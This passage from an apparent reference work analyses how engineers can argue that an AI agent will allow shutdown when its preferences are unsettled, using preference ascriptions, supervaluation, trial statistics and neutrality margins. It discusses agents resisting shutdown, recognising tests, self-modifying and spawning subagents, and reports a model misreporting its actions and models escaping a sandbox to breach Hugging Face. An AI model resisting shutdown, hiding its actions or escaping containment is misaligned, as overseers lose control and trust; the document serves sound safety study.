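Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how someone choosing between a religious life and a secular one could compare the desires she would have as the person each life would make her. Whichever life she chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains. An agent that revises its preferences is in a similar position. If it comes to prefer long runs, it will probably approve of the change, but it might also have approved of staying neutral if it had done so. Its later approval is therefore weak evidence that the change corrected a mistake.

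*Against Utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sobel's paper, quotes a passage that distinguishes idealised responses that track an independent fact from those that constitute the fact. If reflection tracks what an agent already preferred, and two courses of reflection lead to incompatible answers, at least one of them has gone wrong. But if reflection constitutes what the agent prefers, there may have been no fact about which answer was right until the agent reached one.

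The engineer has the same problem on either account. If taking up considerations in one order leads the agent to resist shutdown, it doesn't help her that another order would have been more faithful to its original preferences. She needs every course of reflection that could happen in deployment to leave the agent neutral, or the ones that don't to be unlikely enough for her purposes.

This is also awkward for the underlying-preference view. What an agent prefers now may not determine what it will prefer later, because two agents that start with the same preference gap could end up with different preferences if they consider the same ideas in a different order.

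### Safety under every admissible ascription

An engineer who can't settle what the agent prefers, but wants more than good behaviour in its present state, can use an intermediate condition. It requires that every admissible way of resolving the agent's preferences lead it to keep its neutrality.

More exactly, let A be the set of ascriptions that fit all the evidence about the agent as it is before it reflects, including its choices, its inner workings and its training. Let R be the set of courses of reflection that could happen within the limits the engineer has stated. The condition is that

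for every *a* in A and every *r* in R, an agent with the standards given by *a* would still be neutral after *r*.

Some philosophers treat vague words in a similar way. There may be no fact about exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line. Likewise, there may be no fact about which ascription is right, but the engineer doesn't need one if the agent would keep its neutrality under every ascription.

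The condition is especially relevant to agents that think about themselves. Suppose an agent asks what it really wants and finds several answers that fit everything it knows about itself. It might adopt any of them and act on it from then on. If one answer is that it has always wanted to keep running, the engineer has reason to worry, even if that answer would be no truer than the others when the agent adopted it.

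In practice, her list of ascriptions will be longer than A, because it will include some that further evidence would rule out. This doesn't matter if the agent would keep its neutrality under every ascription on the longer list, because that list includes all of A. She also doesn't have to find out whether the agent's preferences are indeterminate or merely underdetermined.

The condition requires less than the underlying-preference view does. Suppose two accounts of an agent's preferences both fit everything about it. On one, it has a preference gap between running for different lengths of time, and it reliably sticks to its plans. On the other, it wants its choices not to depend on how long it runs, and it cares about this more than anything it could gain by changing. If the agent would stay neutral on either account, it meets the condition, even though there is no fact about which account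 is true. An agent with fully determinate preferences fails the condition if it wants to get rid of its neutrality.

The condition also requires more than good behaviour now. The agent with the hidden preference for long runs allows shutdown in every ordinary test. If the evidence doesn't rule out that the engineer's agent has this preference and would remove its habit of allowing shutdown once it noticed the habit, the condition isn't met. The engineer would then have to find evidence against that description, change the agent, or prevent it from removing the habit.

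### Too strong or too weak

On the dispositional view, the condition is too strong. An agent might never resist shutdown, before or after reflection, and still fail the condition because of a preference ascribed to it that has no effect on what it does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly criticizes theorems about what happens under most variants of an agent's value function, because they are little help in predicting how the agent will actually behave.

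The problem is worse if any ascription of preferences that fits the agent's behaviour is admissible. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse ascription, on which the agent wants to resist shutdown but always does the opposite of what it wants, would then be admissible too. If the agent could fix its perversity by reflecting, perhaps no agent could meet the condition.

So the engineer needs some way to exclude strange ascriptions. Lewis suggested one in his work on meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he preferred interpretations that assign more natural properties, and thought adding was more natural than quadding because quadding means doing different things in different cases. By that test, a false certainty that applies to only one off switch looks rather like quadding. But Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and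 mathematical functions. Even if Lewis was right about interpretation, the naturalness of a description doesn't assure the engineer of what the network will do. She would do better to look for the mechanism an ascription implies, and exclude the ascription if she finds good evidence that the mechanism isn't there.

Someone who holds the dispositional view can also object that the condition adds nothing to the plain claim that the agent would keep its neutrality. If the evidence included everything the agent would do on reflection, it would rule out any ascription that predicted something else, so the condition would be true exactly when that claim was. This seems right about what makes the guarantee true, but the engineer doesn't have all that evidence when she has to decide whether to deploy the agent. Checking the ascriptions that her evidence doesn't rule out is one way to predict what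 the agent will do, and she can set the condition aside if she finds a better way.

On the underlying-preference view, the condition may be too weak, because an agent whose preferences are indeterminate might combine parts of several admissible ascriptions rather than settle on one. Suppose the paperclip agent could be either a neutral+ agent with accurate beliefs or the maximiser with the false certainty, as in the first two rows of the table below. Suppose also that the engineer has shown that either kind of agent would stay neutral.

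| What the agent believes | How it treats the odds | Value of allowing | Value of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can affect the odds | Ignores them | 4 | 2 |
| Both lengths are equally likely whatever it does | Takes them into account | 2 | 1 |
| It can affect the odds | Takes them into account | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The agent allows shutdown under either ascription. But if it reflected and took its beliefs from one ascription and its way of choosing from the other, it would become the agent in the last row, which resists shutdown. That combination predicts resistance that the engineer has never seen. It is therefore not an admissible ascription of the present agent, so the condition as stated doesn't cover it.

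She could extend the condition to cover combinations as well, but the beliefs, preferences and ways of choosing from ten ascriptions can be combined in up to a thousand ways. A defender of the underlying-preference view might say that she needs to know what the agent really prefers to tell which of these combinations it could end up with. That knowledge might shorten the list, but she would still have to find out how the agent revises itself, because even a truly neutral agent could gain by giving up its neutrality.

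## Writing a safety argument when the preferences are not settled

An engineer may have to decide whether to deploy an agent before anyone has settled what it prefers or how it would revise itself. Engineers in safety-critical industries support deployment decisions with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. When Anthropic sketched some safety cases for AI in 2024, it thought a mathematical guarantee that an AI system would be safe in the real world was probably infeasible. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one showing that the probability of catastrophe was below some limit.

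AI developers have only recently started to use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the complexity that new capabilities bring makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, whereas a shutdown guarantee has to hold in deployment.

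On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The decision followed internal tests of the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests.

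Jain's explanation doesn't depend on what the model wanted, because bad behaviour in tests is reason enough to hold a model back, whatever caused it. But good behaviour in the same tests would not have shown that the model was safe, since it might have behaved differently elsewhere. An engineer who wants to deploy an agent therefore needs an argument that goes beyond her test results.

She also has to decide exactly what she is claiming. Gunter and colleagues describe a demanding standard from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt called shutdown instructability. It requires the agent to shut down whenever asked, make sure that people ask whenever continuing would do more harm than good, and never cause harm by shutting down. The shutdown guarantee is mainly about the first requirement, but a safety case should also cover the last, because an agent that obeys by stopping halfway through moving a patient's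 records could cause harm.

### Claiming only what every ascription implies

As the last section described, an agent can stay neutral under every admissible ascription even if there is no fact about its preferences. An engineer can use the same idea to argue about any shutdown choice. She lists the ascriptions that fit her evidence, works out what the agent would do under each, and claims only what every one of them implies.

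Suppose the paperclip agent satisfies Neutrality+, but its training has not settled how much a paperclip in a long run is worth compared with one in a short run. Thornley would settle this by training the agent to be indifferent between an even chance of a prize in a short run and an even chance of the same prize in a long run. Suppose this training only partly works, so that the agent reliably takes the chance of the larger prize when it is more than twice the size of the other, and otherwise picks at random. Its choices then fit any value for a long-run paperclip between half and twice that of a short-run one.

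The table shows how the agent would score its options under three of these ascriptions. Allowing shutdown gives one paperclip if the run is short and three if it is long. Resisting gives none if the run is short and two, four or ten if it is long.

| Value of a long-run paperclip | Allow | Resist for 2 | Resist for 4 | Resist for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
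| 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

If resisting gives two paperclips in a long run, the agent allows shutdown under every ascription, and the engineer can claim that it will. If resisting gives four, the agent allows shutdown under some ascriptions and resists under others. She can't claim that it will allow shutdown, and she should expect it to resist some of the time, because it picks at random when its choices don't determine the exchange rate. If resisting gives ten, the agent resists under every ascription, so she has to keep it out of such situations or find another safeguard.

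The earlier comparison with vague words like "bald" draws on supervaluation, a theory Kit Fine developed in the 1970s. We could make "tall" precise by choosing a height as the cut-off, and many cut-offs would be acceptable. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and neither if they disagree. If the acceptable cut-offs run from 180 to 190 centimetres, it is true that a man of 195 centimetres is tall, but neither true nor false that a man of 185 centimetres is. Acceptable ascriptions of preferences correspond to acceptable cut-offs. The engineer can truly say that the agent prefers allowing shutdown to resisting for two paperclips, because this is true on every acceptable ascription, even if there is no fact about which exchange rate the agent uses.

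Under supervaluation, it can be true that an agent resists shutdown in some situation without being true of any particular situation that the agent resists there. Height works the same way. On every cut-off, some height is the lowest that counts as tall, so it is true that there is a lowest tall height, but no particular height is the lowest on every cut-off. Now suppose that under one ascription of preferences the agent resists only when its task is nearly finished, and under another it resists only when the request comes from someone new. It resists somewhere under each ascription, but there may be no situation in which it resists under both. An engineer therefore needs to look for situations where any of her ascriptions predicts resistance, because she may find none where all of them do.

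The comparison with tallness fails when two ascriptions of preferences give different predictions about whether an agent will resist shutdown. A man of 185 centimetres may be tall by one cut-off and not by another, and there may be nothing more to find out about whether he is tall. But the agent will either resist or not, so the engineer should set up the situation and observe the agent if she can. If she can't, she should leave that situation out of her claim.

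The two main premises of this form of argument are that her list includes every ascription the agent might act on and that she is right about what each one implies. She can check the second by testing some of the predicted choices. She could check the first by showing her evidence to people who did not write the list and paying them for any ascription that fits the evidence and predicts resistance to shutdown.

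The argument fails if the agent acts on an ascription that everyone overlooked, or if it combines parts of several ascriptions, as in the last section. Supervaluationists avoid the equivalent problem by accepting only consistent ways of making related words precise, so that no man can count as both "tall" and "short". An engineer can impose the same requirement on the ascriptions she lists, but she can't make the agent respect it when it reflects.

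She could also include too many ascriptions. If the list contains perverse ones, she may not be able to claim anything about what the agent will do after reflection. Philosophers face a similar problem, because it is itself vague which cut-offs are acceptable. It seems best for her to keep doubtful ascriptions on the list and give a reason in the safety case for each one she removes, so that a reviewer can dispute it.

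### Counting trials without resistance

The engineer could ignore ascriptions and simply count how often the agent resists. If it resists with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it never resists in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, she sets this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by 3,000 clean trials gives the earlier bound of about one in a thousand, or 1,000 cases in a million uses. The true rate could be higher, but then the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 trials without a failure.

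The number of trials grows quickly as the target gets stricter. The practical guarantee suggested earlier allowed only about a one in ten billion chance of resistance per request. Supporting that by counting alone would take about 30 billion clean trials, or 82 years at a million trials a day.

The method is still useful after a single failure. If the agent resists once in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 1.0 to about 1.6 in a thousand. If the failure was serious, though, she would probably want to know what happened in that trial before relying on the new bound.

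The bound assumes that the trials are independent, and many tests that look large contain few independent trials. Suppose the engineer writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the agent's response depends entirely on the scenario, she has 30 independent trials rather than 3,000, so her upper bound is about 10%. Biyani and colleagues found that the wording and timing of a shutdown request can change a model's failure rate severalfold, so she would learn more from many different requests than from repeating the same one.

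Trials also have to last as long as the agent's real sessions. If an agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of starting to resist shutdown at each step, the chance is about 0.1% over a hundred steps and 1% over a thousand. Using results from hundred-step trials to estimate the risk in a thousand-step session would understate it by a factor of ten, even if the agent didn't change as it worked.

The most serious weakness is that the bound covers only situations like those in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI described an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Running the old evaluations more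 times would have tightened the bound without revealing those failures.

If the agent recognised the tests, the bound also doesn't cover situations that it doesn't think are tests. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express. An engineer might do something similar by leaving out any trial in which the agent mentioned that it was being tested. If that removed 2,000 of her 3,000 trials, the upper bound would rise from one in a thousand to three in a thousand.

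She would still count trials in which the agent recognised the test but didn't mention it. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during training. Otherwise, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and might stop mentioning tests without getting any worse at recognising them.

### Leaving a margin for imperfect neutrality

Training may also leave an agent only partly neutral, as DReST did with the language models. The engineer might then ask how far from neutral her agent could be and still allow shutdown.

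The following model is this reference's own illustration, and not part of Thornley's proposal. Suppose that the agent gives a weight of 1 − *e* to Neutrality+ and a weight of *e* to ordinary expected utility. It scores each option by

(1 − *e*) × (average utility over the possible lengths) + *e* × (expected utility).

The agent is neutral if *e* is 0 and an ordinary maximiser of expected utility if *e* is 1. Thornley's formula for Neutrality+ adds up the utilities at each length, while this one averages them to keep the two parts on the same scale. Averaging doesn't change a neutral agent's choices, but it does change the numbers for a mixed one.

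In the original paperclip example, Allow averages 2 paperclips over the two lengths and Resist averages 1, while their expected totals are 1.2 and 1.8. The mixed agent scores them as follows:

- Allow: (1 − *e*) × 2 + *e* × 1.2 = 2 − 0.8*e*
- Resist: (1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × 1.8 = 1 + 0.8*e*

The agent resists only if 1.6*e* is more than 1, so *e* must exceed 0.625. (If it added utilities instead of averaging them, *e* would have to exceed about 0.769.) An agent could therefore be more than halfway to being an ordinary maximiser and still allow shutdown in this case.

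Now suppose the agent can make 1,000 paperclips at the second step instead of two. Allow gives 1 paperclip in a short run and 1,001 in a long one, so the average is 501 and the expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,001 = 101. Resist gives 0 or 1,000, so the average is 500 and the expected total is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.

- Allow: (1 − *e*) × 501 + *e* × 101 = 501 − 400*e*
- Resist: (1 − *e*) × 500 + *e* × 900 = 500 + 400*e*

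The agent now resists if *e* is more than 1/800, or 0.00125. Allow still scores only one paperclip higher on the neutral part, because the agent gives up one paperclip to resist. But Resist scores 799 higher on the expected-utility part, so a small weight on that part is enough to change the agent's choice.

More generally, if resisting costs *c* at each length, raises the chance of a long run by *d*, and the long run is worth *G* more than the short one, the agent resists when

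*e* > *c*/(*dG*).

The engineer's tolerance for unsettled preferences is therefore inversely proportional to the stakes. An agent with *e* equal to 0.01 allows shutdown if the later gain is 2 or 100, but resists if it is 1,000. She would learn little about what that agent would do on a large task from seeing it always allow shutdown on small ones. If the agent loses nothing by resisting, *c* is zero, and any departure from neutrality towards expected utility makes it resist whenever it would gain from a longer run.

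Developers can widen the margin by giving the agent smaller tasks, reducing its power to affect its own shutdown, or making it give up more to resist. Thornley calls his proposal a "third line of defence", alongside training agents to do what people want and to be averse to resisting shutdown. In this model, even an imperfect aversion lets an agent be further from neutral without resisting. If the agent in the example disliked resisting as much as losing 50 paperclips, resisting would lose it the equivalent of 51 paperclips instead of 1, and it would resist only if *e* exceeded about 0.064 instead of 0.00125.

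The weight *e* differs from the engineer's doubt about the agent. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the agent is an ordinary maximiser and that otherwise it is perfectly neutral. In cases where a maximiser would resist, she should put the chance of resistance at 0.1%, however high the stakes are. If she instead knows that *e* is 0.001, she can predict that the agent will reliably allow shutdown when the later gain is below 1,250 paperclips and reliably resist when it is above that.

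To estimate *e*, she can increase the stakes in her tests until the agent starts to resist. If it still allows shutdown when the later gain is 500, with the other numbers unchanged from the example, *e* is at most 0.0025. That would leave a comfortable margin for a job in which the gain never exceeds 100, because the agent would resist there only if *e* were more than 0.0125.

For this argument she needs to know the most the agent could gain in deployment and the least it could lose by resisting. She also needs to know that *e* won't grow. The gain is fairly easy to limit for an agent that processes one batch of invoices, but much harder for one that runs a company for years. She has to measure gains and losses as the agent values them, because it might care little about the extra paperclips in her test and a great deal about some other result of running for longer.

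The model itself may be wrong. A real agent might be fully neutral up to some level of stakes and abandon neutrality beyond it, so tests below that level would not reveal the change. It might also not believe that the stakes in a test were real, and then its restraint would show only that it had little to gain from resisting in a simulation. Both problems are worst at the highest stakes, where the margin is also smallest.

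### Tying the guarantee to a fixed system

If the engineer does not want to predict what her agent could turn into, she can claim only that it will allow shutdown as long as its weights, tools and permissions stay as they were when she tested it. If any of them changes, the claim lapses until she has tested the agent again.

She still needs another argument that the tested agent allows shutdown, because the condition provides no evidence of that. The condition does limit how much that argument has to cover. If the agent can't change its weights, for example, she doesn't have to know which changes it would make.

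OpenAI's current process has some of these features. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release outside the company. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gets broader access. Each move to a new stage should cancel any earlier shutdown guarantee, because a model that stops when asked in a sandbox might not stop when it has new tools.

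A new round of training should cancel the guarantee too. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. That training might remove the faults that led OpenAI to withhold Astra, but it might also introduce new ones, and no one could tell which from Astra's test results.

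Retraining and retesting an agent until it passes can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a developer's agent resists an average of one in a thousand shutdown requests. It has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without resisting. If the developer retrains it 20 times without improving it, and runs 3,000 new trials on each version, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version will never resist during its trials. The developer might then deploy that version and report only that version's results. A safety case should therefore include the number of versions that failed before one passed.

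The engineer can check many of the conditions without knowing anything about the agent's preferences. She can compare the weights on the server to those of the version she tested, and list the agent's tools and permissions. She should keep her records where the agent can't change them. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for transcripts of what its agents do. IT之家 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

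Deciding what has to stay the same is harder. Gunter and colleagues model an agent whose policy never changes, but they note that the model can also describe an agent that learns, if we treat the agent's memory as part of its situation. An agent with fixed weights could refuse to shut down because of notes it wrote to itself a month earlier. The engineer would have to clear its memory between sessions, or test it with the kinds of notes it might build up. She can't stop users from making new requests or the world from changing, so her other arguments need to cover those changes.

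A capable agent might break the conditions itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment, gained access to the internet and breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests give direct evidence of how strong the barriers are, but they will overestimate that strength if the models don't try as hard as they could.

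If an engineer discovers that her agent has rewritten itself, she will naturally want to shut it down, but the guarantee has lapsed and she no longer has a good argument that the agent will let her. Her safety case should include a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as cutting the power to its servers or cancelling its passwords, and she should test that as well. Even this will work only if the agent hasn't copied itself somewhere else.

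The safety argument needs separate conditions for any new agents the AI launches. An engineer could treat each launch as a change that cancels the guarantee, or forbid her agent to launch others. Gunter and colleagues suggest that developers could count an agent as safely shut down only if it has not created any remote subagents, although they warn that this may be hard to measure.

A model can also influence later ones without launching anything, because developers may use its output as training data or use it to grade other models. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines say that developers should be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model so that they can remove its effects. An engineer who found that her agent resisted shutdown would want to trace them too, since a model trained on the agent's output might also have learned to resist.

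### Using the arguments together

A safety case can combine several of these arguments, just as OpenAI uses several layers of protection to depend less on any single layer. How much this helps depends on whether the arguments would fail for the same reason. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If both rely on tests that the agent can recognise, that chance could be as high as 5%.

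Tests of the agent are the main check on the list of ascriptions, the statistical bound and the margin, so an agent that recognises tests could undermine all three. Limits on the agent's tools and permissions are less vulnerable, because they can prevent some kinds of resistance whatever the agent would choose. It therefore makes sense to combine a conditional guarantee with at least one of the other arguments. The table shows how far each argument addresses four threats to a shutdown guarantee.

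| Threat | Every ascription | Statistical bound | Margin | Conditional guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New situations | Yes, if the list is complete | Only situations like those tested | Only within the limits on gain and cost | Partly, by restricting tools and permissions |
| Reflection | Yes, if it also covers combinations of ascriptions | Only reflection like that in the trials | Only if the agent stays close to neutral | Partly, by clearing memory between sessions |
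| Self-modification | Only if it covers every change the agent could make | No, unless the trials include modified versions | Only for small departures from neutrality | Yes, while the barriers hold |
| Successors | Only with separate lists for them | Only if the trials include them | No, unless their own margins are known | Yes, if the agent can't launch or train others without a new review |
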